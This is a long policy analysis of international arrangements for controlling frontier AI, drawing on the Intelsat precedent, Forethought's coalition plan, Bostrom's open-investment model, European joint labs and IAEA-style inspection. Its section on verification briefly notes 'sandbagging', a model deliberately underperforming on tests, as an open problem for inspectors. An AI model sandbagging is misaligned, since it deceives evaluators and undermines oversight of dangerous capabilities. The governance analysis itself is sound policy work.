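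The United States could settle ordinary matters with its own votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed another 12.5 points from other members, which Britain and France could supply together. If members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the Europeans could delay the United States on these matters but could not stop it if those three sided with it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

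COMSAT managed the system and hired manufacturers to build the satellites. The first went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Members could use inventions from the project's contracts without paying royalties, but the treaty excluded anything to do with rockets, which can also carry warheads. This let the United States share satellite technology without sharing missile technology. An AI system would be much harder to divide this way, because the same weights can help design a drug or break into a power grid.

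### How American dominance declined

The allies accepted an American majority partly because it was temporary. The interim treaty committed the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, and all sides expected the Europeans to have more bargaining power by then. Talks began in 1969, and Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview published by Comsat History that the central question was how to internationalise a body that had been "very much a creature of the United States".

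The permanent rules took effect in 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) capped each member at 40% of the board's votes, however much it used the system. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors regardless of their weight. With 40%, the United States could still block the first route, but on a board of about 20, 17 other governors could overrule it by the second. COMSAT lost its role as manager by 1979.

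American influence kept shrinking as other countries made more use of the satellites. By 1996 the American share was down to 19%, still the largest of the 139 members' shares, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Undersea cables and private satellite companies were taking much of Intelsat's business, and some of its owners complained that it was too slow to adapt.

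The United States still had power over Intelsat despite losing votes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) acknowledged that the country could "influence, but not control" Intelsat, so the committee's bill used the American market as leverage. Under the bill, Intelsat could not sell directly to American customers until it became a private company, and the United States would leave if Intelsat did not privatize properly. Intelsat went private in 2001.

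The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, gave each member one vote. According to a declassified CIA memorandum, this equality meant little in practice because only the Soviet Union had the rockets and spacecraft technology. Members of an AI coalition would face a similar problem if one of them had most of the skilled staff and half the machines.

### Counting the votes

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would receive 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale in stages. Votes would follow equity, except that companies would have no votes.

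A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include choosing the developer, deciding what values and loyalties the AI should have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

The following figures are calculated from these shares and do not appear in the proposal. If all the equity carried votes, the United States (52%) and the eight smaller founders (15%) would together have 67%, barely above the required 66.7%. The smaller founders would average 1.9% each, so if one of average size refused, the remaining founders would have 65.1% and need votes from outside the group. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else would have only 48%.

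The result changes if some of the equity carries no votes.

| Equity that carries votes | Calculation | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52 ÷ 100 | 52% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 52 ÷ 77 | 67.5% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 52 ÷ 90 | 57.8% |
| Only the founders' 67% | 52 ÷ 67 | 77.6% |

If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would pass the two-thirds mark without any ally. It would reach exactly two thirds once 22 of the 23 points carried no votes (52 ÷ 78). The project could begin in much the same position, because nobody would own those shares before the first sale. The treaty would have to specify whether unsold shares count.

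It would also have to specify whether the 10% carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership but not of good standing, which suggests the 10% carries no votes. In that case, the United States would have 77.6% of the votes until other governments bought shares.

The founders' rule would then be the only check on a major decision. The United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block the decision. But this rule appears only in the main text of the proposal. The draft treaty at the end requires two thirds of the votes and does not mention a count of founders. This may be an oversight, but if governments signed the draft as it stands, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone.

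The negotiators of 1964 avoided this problem by requiring 12.5 points on top of the largest member's votes, so the United States could never meet the requirement alone, however large its share became. An AI treaty could use the same rule as a second safeguard.

### Dividing the key

Encrypted weights can't be run without a key, a short number that can be divided among several holders. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, or a similar method, so that six of the nine founders are needed to unlock the weights.

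For example, the method can divide a key among three holders so that any two of them can recover it. If the key is 7, it can be the starting height of a straight line that rises by 3 with each step, reaching 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. Each holder gets one of those three points. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to its starting height, 7. One holder alone learns nothing useful, since lines through a single point can start at any height.

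A scheme that requires six holders replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). Each of the nine founders gets one point. Real systems also use a special kind of arithmetic so that five holders together know no more about the key than one holder alone.

Any four founders could therefore keep the weights locked by refusing, because only five would be left. The Five Eyes countries would need one more founder to reach six, and the four chip-supplying countries could block them by all refusing. The nine founders can form 84 groups of six, 28 of them without the United States.

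This does not match the voting rules, under which the United States could veto any vote to deploy a model. The United States could not stop six allies from unlocking a model if they had a copy of the encrypted file, which they might well have, since half the data centres would be outside the United States. This might reassure the allies but probably not an American president.

### Stored weights and weights in use

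A divided key works well for a model in storage. If a thief steals a backup, or one founder seizes it, the file is useless without the other founders' parts of the key. The founders could also lock away a model they considered too dangerous to run, and no government could unlock it alone if it later changed its mind. But if four founders lost their parts, nobody could open that copy again.

The machines that run a model have to decrypt its weights, and anyone who gets into those machines may be able to copy the weights. The copy would remain even if the founders withdrew their consent the next day. A model that served customers or did research around the clock would be decrypted nearly all the time. Training continually produces new weights, so an unencrypted version exists before anyone can encrypt it.

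Forethought proposes the divided key mainly to protect against American defection, for example if the United States created AGI and then took full control of the data centres. But the key would help least in that situation, because the new model would probably already be running and half the machines would be on American soil. Chips that unlock weights only inside the processor could make copying harder, but a government that controlled a data centre would have time, engineers and physical access to the chips. The proposal includes the divided key only "if technically feasible".

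The contractors are another weak point. If American companies trained the model, their staff would know the methods, and the US government might be able to have them build a second version without unlocking the first.

### A kill switch for every founder

Kill switches would partly close this gap, because they stop machines that are already running. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to them. If American troops took over a data centre and began using the model against the founders' wishes, an ally could shut the machines down.

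The host could prevent a shutdown by cutting the line to the switch or replacing the equipment that responds to it. Engineers could design the machines to stop whenever they lost the signal, so that cutting the line would shut them down, but then a damaged cable could also halt the whole project. The switch also would not stop a copy of the system on machines the other founders did not know about.

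Forethought does not say whether one founder could use the switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop a project that the other eight wanted to continue. Blackmail and hacking would also be easier than under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, because an attacker would need to compromise only one leader's office. That strategy's threshold of about 30% would require three founders to act together, which would be safer but would slow the response to a real seizure.

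Remote switches would also rule out the strictest security, which cuts a data centre off from outside networks. The founders could instead post their own officers at each site, but they would then depend on the host's soldiers to leave those officers alone.

Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. It mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed part of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the allies destroyed every chip outside the United States, the United States would still have half of the original total.

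### Compared with the alternatives

Forethought tentatively considers a coalition the most desirable feasible option, after comparing it with a US-only project, regulated private companies and a worldwide project under the United Nations.

The main advantage over a US-only project is that no single country would control superintelligence. Each ally would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. Leaders who want to rule as dictators are also fairly rare in democracies, so most members' leaders would probably resist if one of them tried to seize power. This is a good argument for sharing decisions, but it depends on safeguards that work after AGI exists, when the divided key and the switches are weakest. The founders' rule would still give allies a legal right to object in advance, which they would not have in a US-only project.

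Forethought also thinks that pooled resources might give a coalition a larger lead than the United States would have alone, which would allow more time to stop when a model looked dangerous. But nine governments would probably decide more slowly than one and would give spies more places to look. Spreading the data centres among them would make it harder to reach RAND's highest security level, because each site would need the same protection.

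The case for a coalition over regulated companies is much like the case for a single American project, and so are the objections about concentrated power and lost competition. Forethought has become less sure of its proposal since first writing it, partly because it now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI do what people intend. The difficulties companies had containing their own models in 2026 make that harder to believe, but these difficulties would persist under the coalition because it would hire the same companies.

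Forethought prefers the coalition to a United Nations project, which would be more legitimate but less feasible and would give more away to authoritarian governments. It admits that the coalition's nine founders are unrepresentative and that this is unjust to most of the world's people. The case for accepting these founders depends almost entirely on whether the United States would join.

### Would the United States join?

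Forethought lists several benefits for the United States. Other countries would help pay for training runs that might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and some of their best researchers might be more willing to take part. Supplier countries could also prioritize American orders for chips and chipmaking machines.

Sharing the cost may be less attractive to the United States than it seems. If countries in good standing received their 10% free, the United States would pay 52 ÷ 90, or about 58%, of the capital. Companies now pay for frontier training with private money, so the US Treasury would save money only if it had already decided to fund a project of its own.

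Allies could also pressure the United States by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, or start a joint project without the United States. Forethought admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power. It also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the coalition would ask little of Washington.

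This last argument applies better to the votes than to the rest of the plan. The United States would give up little by accepting a 52% share of the votes, but a great deal by letting foreign leaders turn off American data centres. The switches and the divided key are the parts the allies need most, and the parts an American government would be most likely to strike out. Without them, the allies would have a minority stake in an American project, with some right to be heard.

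American policy in 2026 suggests little interest in sharing control. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June shut out Canadians and Britons along with everyone else. But it also gave allies a reason to negotiate together, as the Europeans did before 1964, because each had seen how little it could do alone.

Timing could also be an obstacle. In 1964 the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up little by promising to renegotiate. The draft AI treaty contains a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But if AGI widened the American lead, the United States would have less reason to give up its majority, as Forethought recognised in its study of Intelsat. The allies would be wise to settle the permanent rules before AGI.

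Forethought thinks a deal is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. But it thinks they are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, which would make a deal less likely.

### China outside the founding group

The plan invites China to join but does not make it a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. China would therefore hold no part of the key and have no access to the switches.

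China's votes would not protect it either. If every country were in good standing, China's population would entitle it to about 0.9% of the equity, just under the 1% needed for a board seat. It could buy more, but even if it bought the entire 23% and every country in good standing voted with it, the founders could still overrule them all with their 67%.

As a non-member in good standing, China would have to stop frontier training without gaining the right to buy advanced chips, which the draft treaty reserves for members. It would also have to refrain from cyberattacks on members, who would decide by vote whether it had complied. In return it would get some profits and a promise about its sovereignty. The draft treaty gives China no right to inspect the project's data centres and no way to enforce the promise once the members had superintelligence.

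Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The larger training runs would make this more likely, since their stated purpose is to get decisively ahead. Beijing would see a coalition with an American majority speeding up while asking China to stop. The rewards might persuade a country with no serious chance of building AGI, but they offer much less to one whose developers are close behind the Americans.

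Intelsat faced a milder version of this problem. The Soviet Union was behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international system, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. Intersputnik started only in 1971 and stayed small. China has far more reason to compete over AGI, and more ability to do so.

The satellite treaty offers one hopeful precedent. Taiwan's government withdrew from Intelsat in December 1976, and China joined the following year. But by then the United States had given up its majority, and China was joining a telephone network that could not be used to overpower it. To attract China early, an AI coalition would probably have to give it the power to block major decisions, which the founders' shares currently prevent.

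## Shares for other countries: an open-investment company or a joint project

Most countries could neither found the coalition that Forethought proposes nor build a frontier model alone. Two other proposals are meant to address their fear of being shut out. One would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in the company that builds AGI. The other would have mid-sized countries pool their chips, money and researchers to build a frontier model themselves.

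### A company open to every investor

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues for selling shares. He is mainly concerned with AGI capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, jobs and national security. One or more companies would develop it under the laws of the country where they are based, and people all over the world would own shares in them. Bostrom thinks the AI industry already roughly fits this description, so he offers the model partly as a reason not to nationalise the industry.

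In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American firm, AGI Corp, sells shares to savers, pension funds, charities and governments. Rivals of the United States could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government could help the firm build a long lead by giving it tax breaks, letting it buy competitors and keeping advanced chips from them. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company would be better than several.

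The firm could sell three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The table applies those numbers to an invented issue of 1,000 shares.

| Class | Who could hold it | Shares | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 vote) | Anyone | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B (10 votes) | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI | 90 | 9% | 7.6% |
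| C (1,000 votes) | Founders and other key parties | 10 | 1% | 84.7% |

A country that bought 200 class A shares, the full 20%, would have 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only illustrations and that he would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread. But he also suggests using several share classes to let founders keep much of their control, and founders would probably insist on it.

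The host government would set the safety rules. The United States could ban a dangerous product, halt work on stronger models until the company met certain standards, and require background checks on staff. If AI improved very quickly, ordinary rule-making would be too slow, so Bostrom suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously. The company could also refuse to sell a harmful product, though if there were several companies, another might sell it instead.

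### Why Bostrom prefers company law

A company can start under existing law with private money, and governments can add a treaty later. Courts have long experience with property rights and company law, and powerful people already depend on both. A new international body might take years to negotiate, and nobody could know beforehand how well its rules would hold up under pressure.

Bostrom also argues that when politicians, business leaders and pension funds in many countries own part of AGI Corp, they all have something to lose if a government seizes it. He compares this to multinationals that build in countries with unreliable courts and bring in prominent local families as co-investors. He also expects the company and the government to check each other, which would make it harder for either to take all the power.

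However, company law has never had to protect anything as valuable as the firm he describes. Bostrom concedes that AGI companies may be more tempting targets than arms manufacturers, because they would make enormous profits, employ few people and take the blame for job losses.

### What a share gives a foreign owner

Shares would not give foreign governments custody of the weights, but these governments could influence AGI Corp in other ways, such as regulating its products in their own countries or lobbying Washington. If the company's charter committed it to a public purpose, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting it. But existing American rules on foreign investment let officials block a large share purchase or restrict a foreign investor's votes and access to information.

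Shareholders in a listed company learn more about it than outsiders learn about a private one. But Bostrom says disclosure is one reason AI companies have stayed private, and he suggests listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda as one way to disclose less. Foreigners could then invest, but they would learn less about the company they partly owned.

Custody would change only if the company put some of its machines abroad. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres, and perhaps copies of the weights, across several countries as far as security allows. If the United States then broke its promises, the other hosts could seize whatever was on their soil. This is weak protection for the weights, because an American government with a copy at home would lose nothing if France took another, but it works better for the computers, which can't be copied.

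Bostrom also suggests a kill switch that several countries would control together. Each would regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to shut the data centres down. The United States couldn't keep them running by cutting the cable, because that would also stop the messages. The other weaknesses of the switches in Forethought's plan would remain.

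### Whether the host would keep its word

In a crisis, governments don't always respect foreign property. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Chinese officials would surely think of this before buying a fifth of AGI Corp.

The host could also cut foreigners off from the technology without touching anyone's shares, as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 did with two Anthropic models. Bostrom's safeguards mainly protect against confiscation, punitive taxes and forced sales, but a foreign government in a crisis may care more about losing the technology than about losing its dividends.

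Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of advanced AI, and that China might therefore keep its own project going even if it owned many shares and trusted Washington to respect them. He argues that the realistic alternatives are worse, because a rival would get neither profits nor votes from an American government project or a closely held private company, and so would have even more reason to race. Owning shares might make a rival's own effort a little less urgent, and governments could add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts.

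This is a reasonable defence of wider ownership, but the claimed effect is small. It also depends on a rival's leaders caring about their investments when they fear for their country's independence.

### People too poor to invest

The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks what they would have otherwise. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

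Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient for ownership would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which makes his open-investment model somewhat less unequal than nationalisation.

The company's better score means little for the people the objection is about. The company scores better largely because well-off people outside the United States can invest, but someone with no savings owns nothing in either case. The estimate also covers share ownership, not voting control, and the table above shows that the two can differ widely.

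Bostrom's better reply is that governments, charities, religious organisations and perhaps a fund under the United Nations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. Taxes on the profits could pay for public services or foreign aid. But most of the tax on the company itself would go to the host country, which he admits is a reason for other countries to prefer an Intelsat for AGI. He also considers the possibility that AGI creates so much wealth that one generous owner could make everybody rich, but he doesn't base his argument on it.

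### Dependency or weakness

Even a country with many shares would depend on models that a foreign government could withhold. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that mid-sized countries build their own together. It calls these countries "AI bridge powers" because they have good researchers, data and some computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

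The memo describes a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI has a supplier that could copy its data, keep back the best models or cut off the service. A country that limits its use of foreign AI to avoid this may fall behind others in industry, science and war.

Another option is to download a model whose weights are public. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these models were only about three months behind the best closed ones, but think this option will get worse. Licences may forbid military use, security agencies may stop developers from releasing more dangerous models, and running a whole economy on second-best AI makes it less efficient.

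Downloading openly published weights is probably a better option for other countries than it gets credit for. A country that has downloaded a model's weights has custody of that model and depends on foreign developers only for the next one. The argument for a joint project is therefore strongest if developers stop publishing their best weights, which they may well do.

### Pooling the computers

The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same however many countries share it. That is the economic case for pooling. The memo projects these costs for the world's leading projects by extending past growth:

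| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training figures leave out researchers' pay, and a developer also has to fund many experiments besides the final run. Some forecasts are much higher. Abecassis and colleagues note that Amodei expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

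The memo puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, which would give the EU a fifteenth of the US total. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey of Uppsala University, who argued for a partnership in August 2026, put Europe at roughly a tenth of the US total. The two estimates have different dates and may count different countries, but both show a very large gap. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect much of it to remain through 2030.

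Europe's chips are also scattered, and no single European site has enough power for a frontier training run. Distributed training might get round this. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data and combine their results after every step, so they need extremely fast connections. Distributed methods let each data centre train its own copy of the model for many steps before the centres exchange their changes, average them and continue from the same new version.

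Suppose that each exchange involves two terabytes, that the line between the centres carries 400 gigabits a second, and that one training step takes ten seconds:

- 16 trillion bits ÷ 400 billion = 40 seconds for each exchange.
- With an exchange after every step, the chips work for 10 seconds and wait for 40, so they are idle 80% of the time.
- With an exchange after every 500 steps, they work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 40, so they are idle less than 1% of the time.

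Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, one of whom co-wrote a RAND report on distributed training, caution that nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. Distributed training lets countries combine the chips they have, but it doesn't give them more.

It also creates a security problem. In the example, each centre has a complete working copy of the model and sends out a file as big as the weights about every 84 minutes. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard would instead keep the weights inside one facility and make its outgoing line very slow. The partners could allow traffic only between their own sites, but the model would then be only as safe as the worst-guarded site.

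Abecassis and colleagues have other reasons for optimism. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. The memo also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return.

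### The European Frontier AI Initiative

France, Germany and the European Commission planned a joint non-profit laboratory called the Frontier AI Initiative, due to start in the first quarter of 2026. According to *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, they were open to partners from outside Europe. The centre suggested involving Canada, Switzerland and Britain.

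On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which appears to be the same project under a new name (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. Public computing centres will provide machine time, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year later than first planned.

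The private money comes to €160 million a year, while the memo's estimate for a single leading training run in 2027 is $2.8 billion. EFAI can do useful research on that budget, but it can't match the leaders by copying their methods.

More computing power may arrive later. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. But the EU opened bidding only in July 2026, for up to seven sites. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reports that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. A European laboratory would therefore remain subject to American export controls long after it stopped depending on American models.

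### Whether another developer would make the world safer

The argument for a new developer is that it would spread control. No single government could cut off all the best models, and members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from the rest of the world. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that customers have no say in how a developer trains and tests its models, whereas members of a partnership would. A public project under less pressure to sell could also spend more on making its models reliable.

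Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that this wouldn't make a partnership "safety-leaning by default". Its governments would have paid billions to catch up, and Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the benefits for members. The memo also lets the members decide whether to license their models, run them centrally or publish the weights. Publishing the weights would end dependency for everyone, but it would also end custody. The memo doesn't say who could order a shutdown.

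Bostrom points out that another competitor close behind could also discourage the leading developer from pausing for safety work. The leaders could ignore a European project that stayed a year behind, but its members would remain partly dependent. Reaching the frontier would make the members independent, while giving the leaders one more rival to worry about.

Theft, by contrast, is a danger even before the project succeeds. CFG warns that valuable research would make the laboratory a target for spies, and a model somewhat behind the best could still be dangerous if stolen. Bostrom doubts that an international project could keep secrets if its staff came from many countries and some had diplomatic protection. American companies have the same problem, and the best of them are only around the middle of RAND's security scale. But a new project would add several more sites to guard and would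 start with no experience of guarding them.

On its present budget EFAI is unlikely to speed up the race by much, so for now its security matters more than its effect on competitors. That could change if its budget grows, and European leaders have differed on how fast development should go. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for frontier development to be paced, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In December, Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quoted President Macron as saying that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race".

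## National custody under international inspection

Countries that can't build a frontier model could ask for a right to inspect other countries' models. The weights and machines would stay with the companies or governments that hold them now, and an international body would check that these holders follow agreed rules. Supporters usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants without owning them.

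*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the more detailed designs, with four institutions that governments could build gradually over years or decades.

### Four institutions that support one another

Each government would first regulate developers within its borders. Developers would notify the government before any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times MAGIC's limit, and might later need its approval. They would also report how they protect model weights, give auditors anonymised records of how they use their largest data centres, and let independent testers examine each model before release. A company that refused could lose the right to build up a large stock of advanced chips. Belfield expected international rules of this kind to apply to only five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

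An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology, for example by providing training and computing power. This would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join. Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres. Trager and colleagues have proposed a body that would instead mainly certify whole countries, much as the UN's aviation agency does.

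A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency's certificate some value by barring countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. Belfield models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. The agreement would start with a registry and an identity number for every chip, then add records of each transfer, random audits and security features inside the chips. Belfield thinks suppliers could control chips more easily than nuclear goods. Each item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

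Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in a joint project, which would start as a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield proposes this partly because of cost. If past trends continue, a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford.

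| Institution | Main task | What it gives the others |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Getting notices, records and test results from developers | Something for the agency to check |
| International AI Agency | Setting standards and inspecting | A certificate showing which countries may buy chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Keeping advanced chips from uncertified countries | A penalty for cheating, and a count of the chips |
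| Allied project | Training frontier models jointly | Fewer and better guarded sites to inspect |

Domestic regulation is now weakest in the United States, where it matters most. When Belfield wrote, an order by President Biden required American developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his order of June 2026 sets up only a voluntary preview.

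The agency's inspectors also need to look neutral, and the allied project would make that harder. The countries that controlled the supply of chips would own the leading AI project too, so a Chinese official could reasonably see the whole scheme as a way of keeping China behind. Governments could set up the agency without the allied project, and China would probably be more willing to join if they did.

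### What inspectors could check

These arrangements depend on what inspectors can find out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably change this. The study deliberately assumes difficult conditions: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better methods quickly reduce the compute needed, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

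States can already use satellite images and intelligence to find large data centres and estimate their power supply. With the owner's cooperation, inspectors could also check chip serial numbers against the makers' sales records. Data-centre records would show how the operator says it used the chips.

Belfield describes a way to test those records remotely, which Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes back late, the chip was probably running something else. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, which protects the operator's secrets but limits what the auditor can prove.

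To learn what the chips were computing, Harack and colleagues suggest installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building one extra data centre that both sides have checked and trust. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. A device on the data centre's cables makes a "fingerprint" of the data going in and out of the chips. This is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data.
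2. The inspectors receive the fingerprints as the work happens, so the operator can't rewrite the record later.
3. Some weeks afterwards, they choose a few pieces of work at random.
4. The operator sends the original data and code for those pieces to the trusted data centre, which confirms that the fingerprints match and runs the work again.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the work was what the operator had declared.

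Inspectors would re-run only a small sample of the work, since repeating all of it would need as many chips as the original. They would also have to allow for tiny rounding differences between machines doing the same calculation.

| Method | What it would show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Where large data centres are | States use it now |
| Chip counts | Whether chips are where their owner says | Possible with existing methods, once there is a registry |
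| Data-centre records | What the operator says the chips did | Possible once the law requires them |
| Puzzles sent to random chips | Whether a chip is busy | Needs trials |
| Re-running samples of work | What the chips computed | Needs new devices and a shared site |

Rules for AI inside weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years, because weapons move around and armies keep them secret. Testing a model's abilities is also difficult, and Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems. Inspectors may therefore be able to confirm the size of a training run well before they can judge how dangerous the resulting model is.

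### A suspected hidden training run

Suppose a company in a certified country secretly trains a model of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 90 days, using the leading chips of 2023:

- One chip × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.
- 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>) = about 32,000 chips.

The company tells its regulator that these chips are answering customers' questions. Then an employee tips off the International AI Agency.

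The inspectors first check the serial numbers and find every chip in its place. They then read the usage records and send puzzles to a random sample of chips. The chips are busy, as the company said, but the inspectors can't tell from the puzzles whether the chips are training a model or answering questions. With today's methods, the investigation would probably end here unless the employee had copied some documents.

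If the company's data centre had the recording devices, the inspectors could choose some of the fingerprints and ask for the questions and answers behind them. The company would be unable to produce any that matched. It might blame a fault or refuse to cooperate, so the treaty would have to treat an unexplained gap as a violation.

The agency would then inform the national regulator, which could stop the run and punish the company. But the government itself might be behind the run, and the agency would have no way to stop it. The agency could only withdraw the country's certificate, after which other countries would stop selling it chips. This embargo might delay the country's next model, but it would come too late to prevent the current run.

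A country that cheated more carefully would move the chips to a secret site, but inspectors would have a good chance of catching this by checking a small random sample. Say the country has a million registered chips, of which 32,000, or 3.2%, are missing. If inspectors ask to see 100 chosen at random, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.968<sup>100</sup>, or about 4%, so they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. This check covers only registered chips, so a country could evade it by using chips that it had smuggled in, made itself or bought before the registry began.

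### Better software and smaller hoards

Progress in software would make such a site harder to find. If the compute needed for a given result had kept halving every eight months since Belfield's paper came out in September 2024, the hidden run would now need about a tenth as many chips, or 3,200. The same check of 100 chips would find a gap only 27% of the time. Inspectors would have to check about 930 chips to get back to 95%.

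That is still a manageable number, so counting registered chips could still work after several more years of such progress. The bigger difficulty is that a country could smuggle 3,200 chips much more easily than 32,000.

Belfield admits that large advances in software or distributed training would make his scheme much less attractive. He also expects the 10<sup>26</sup> limit to rise, so that it still covers only the few largest models. A limit meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall instead. A government that follows Belfield will therefore gradually stop hearing about models that would have alarmed it in 2024.

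Harack and colleagues reply that verification can also extend to small data centres, and to running models as well as training them. This may be technically possible, but a scheme that spread from ten companies to ordinary businesses would lose much of its political appeal.

### Could inspectors steal what they inspect?

An inspector who can see how a rival trains its models may take the methods back to their own country. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. The 1946 plan ran into the same problem.

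Re-running samples of work could ease the problem, because inspectors would never handle the weights. In 1946, by contrast, nobody could check a nuclear plant without seeing inside it.

The recording devices would create a new risk, because a spy could use a foreign-designed box on a data centre's cables to steal information. If hardware limited each device to sending out one 256-bit fingerprint a second, a spy who took over a device would need about 2,000 years to smuggle out a two-terabyte model. However, the same line could carry about five words a second, which is fast enough to leak a training method.

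Both sides would therefore have to examine the devices closely before trusting them. Harack and colleagues recommend using open designs for the equipment, keeping only the content of the tests secret, and locating AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. These precautions should be enough for a commercial data centre. A military data centre would be much harder to open to inspectors, although it is the kind a rival would most want to check.

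### The atomic agency's record

The IAEA's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power stations. Its inspections are now extensive, and by Belfield's count 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. He argues from this history that an AI agency could also start small.

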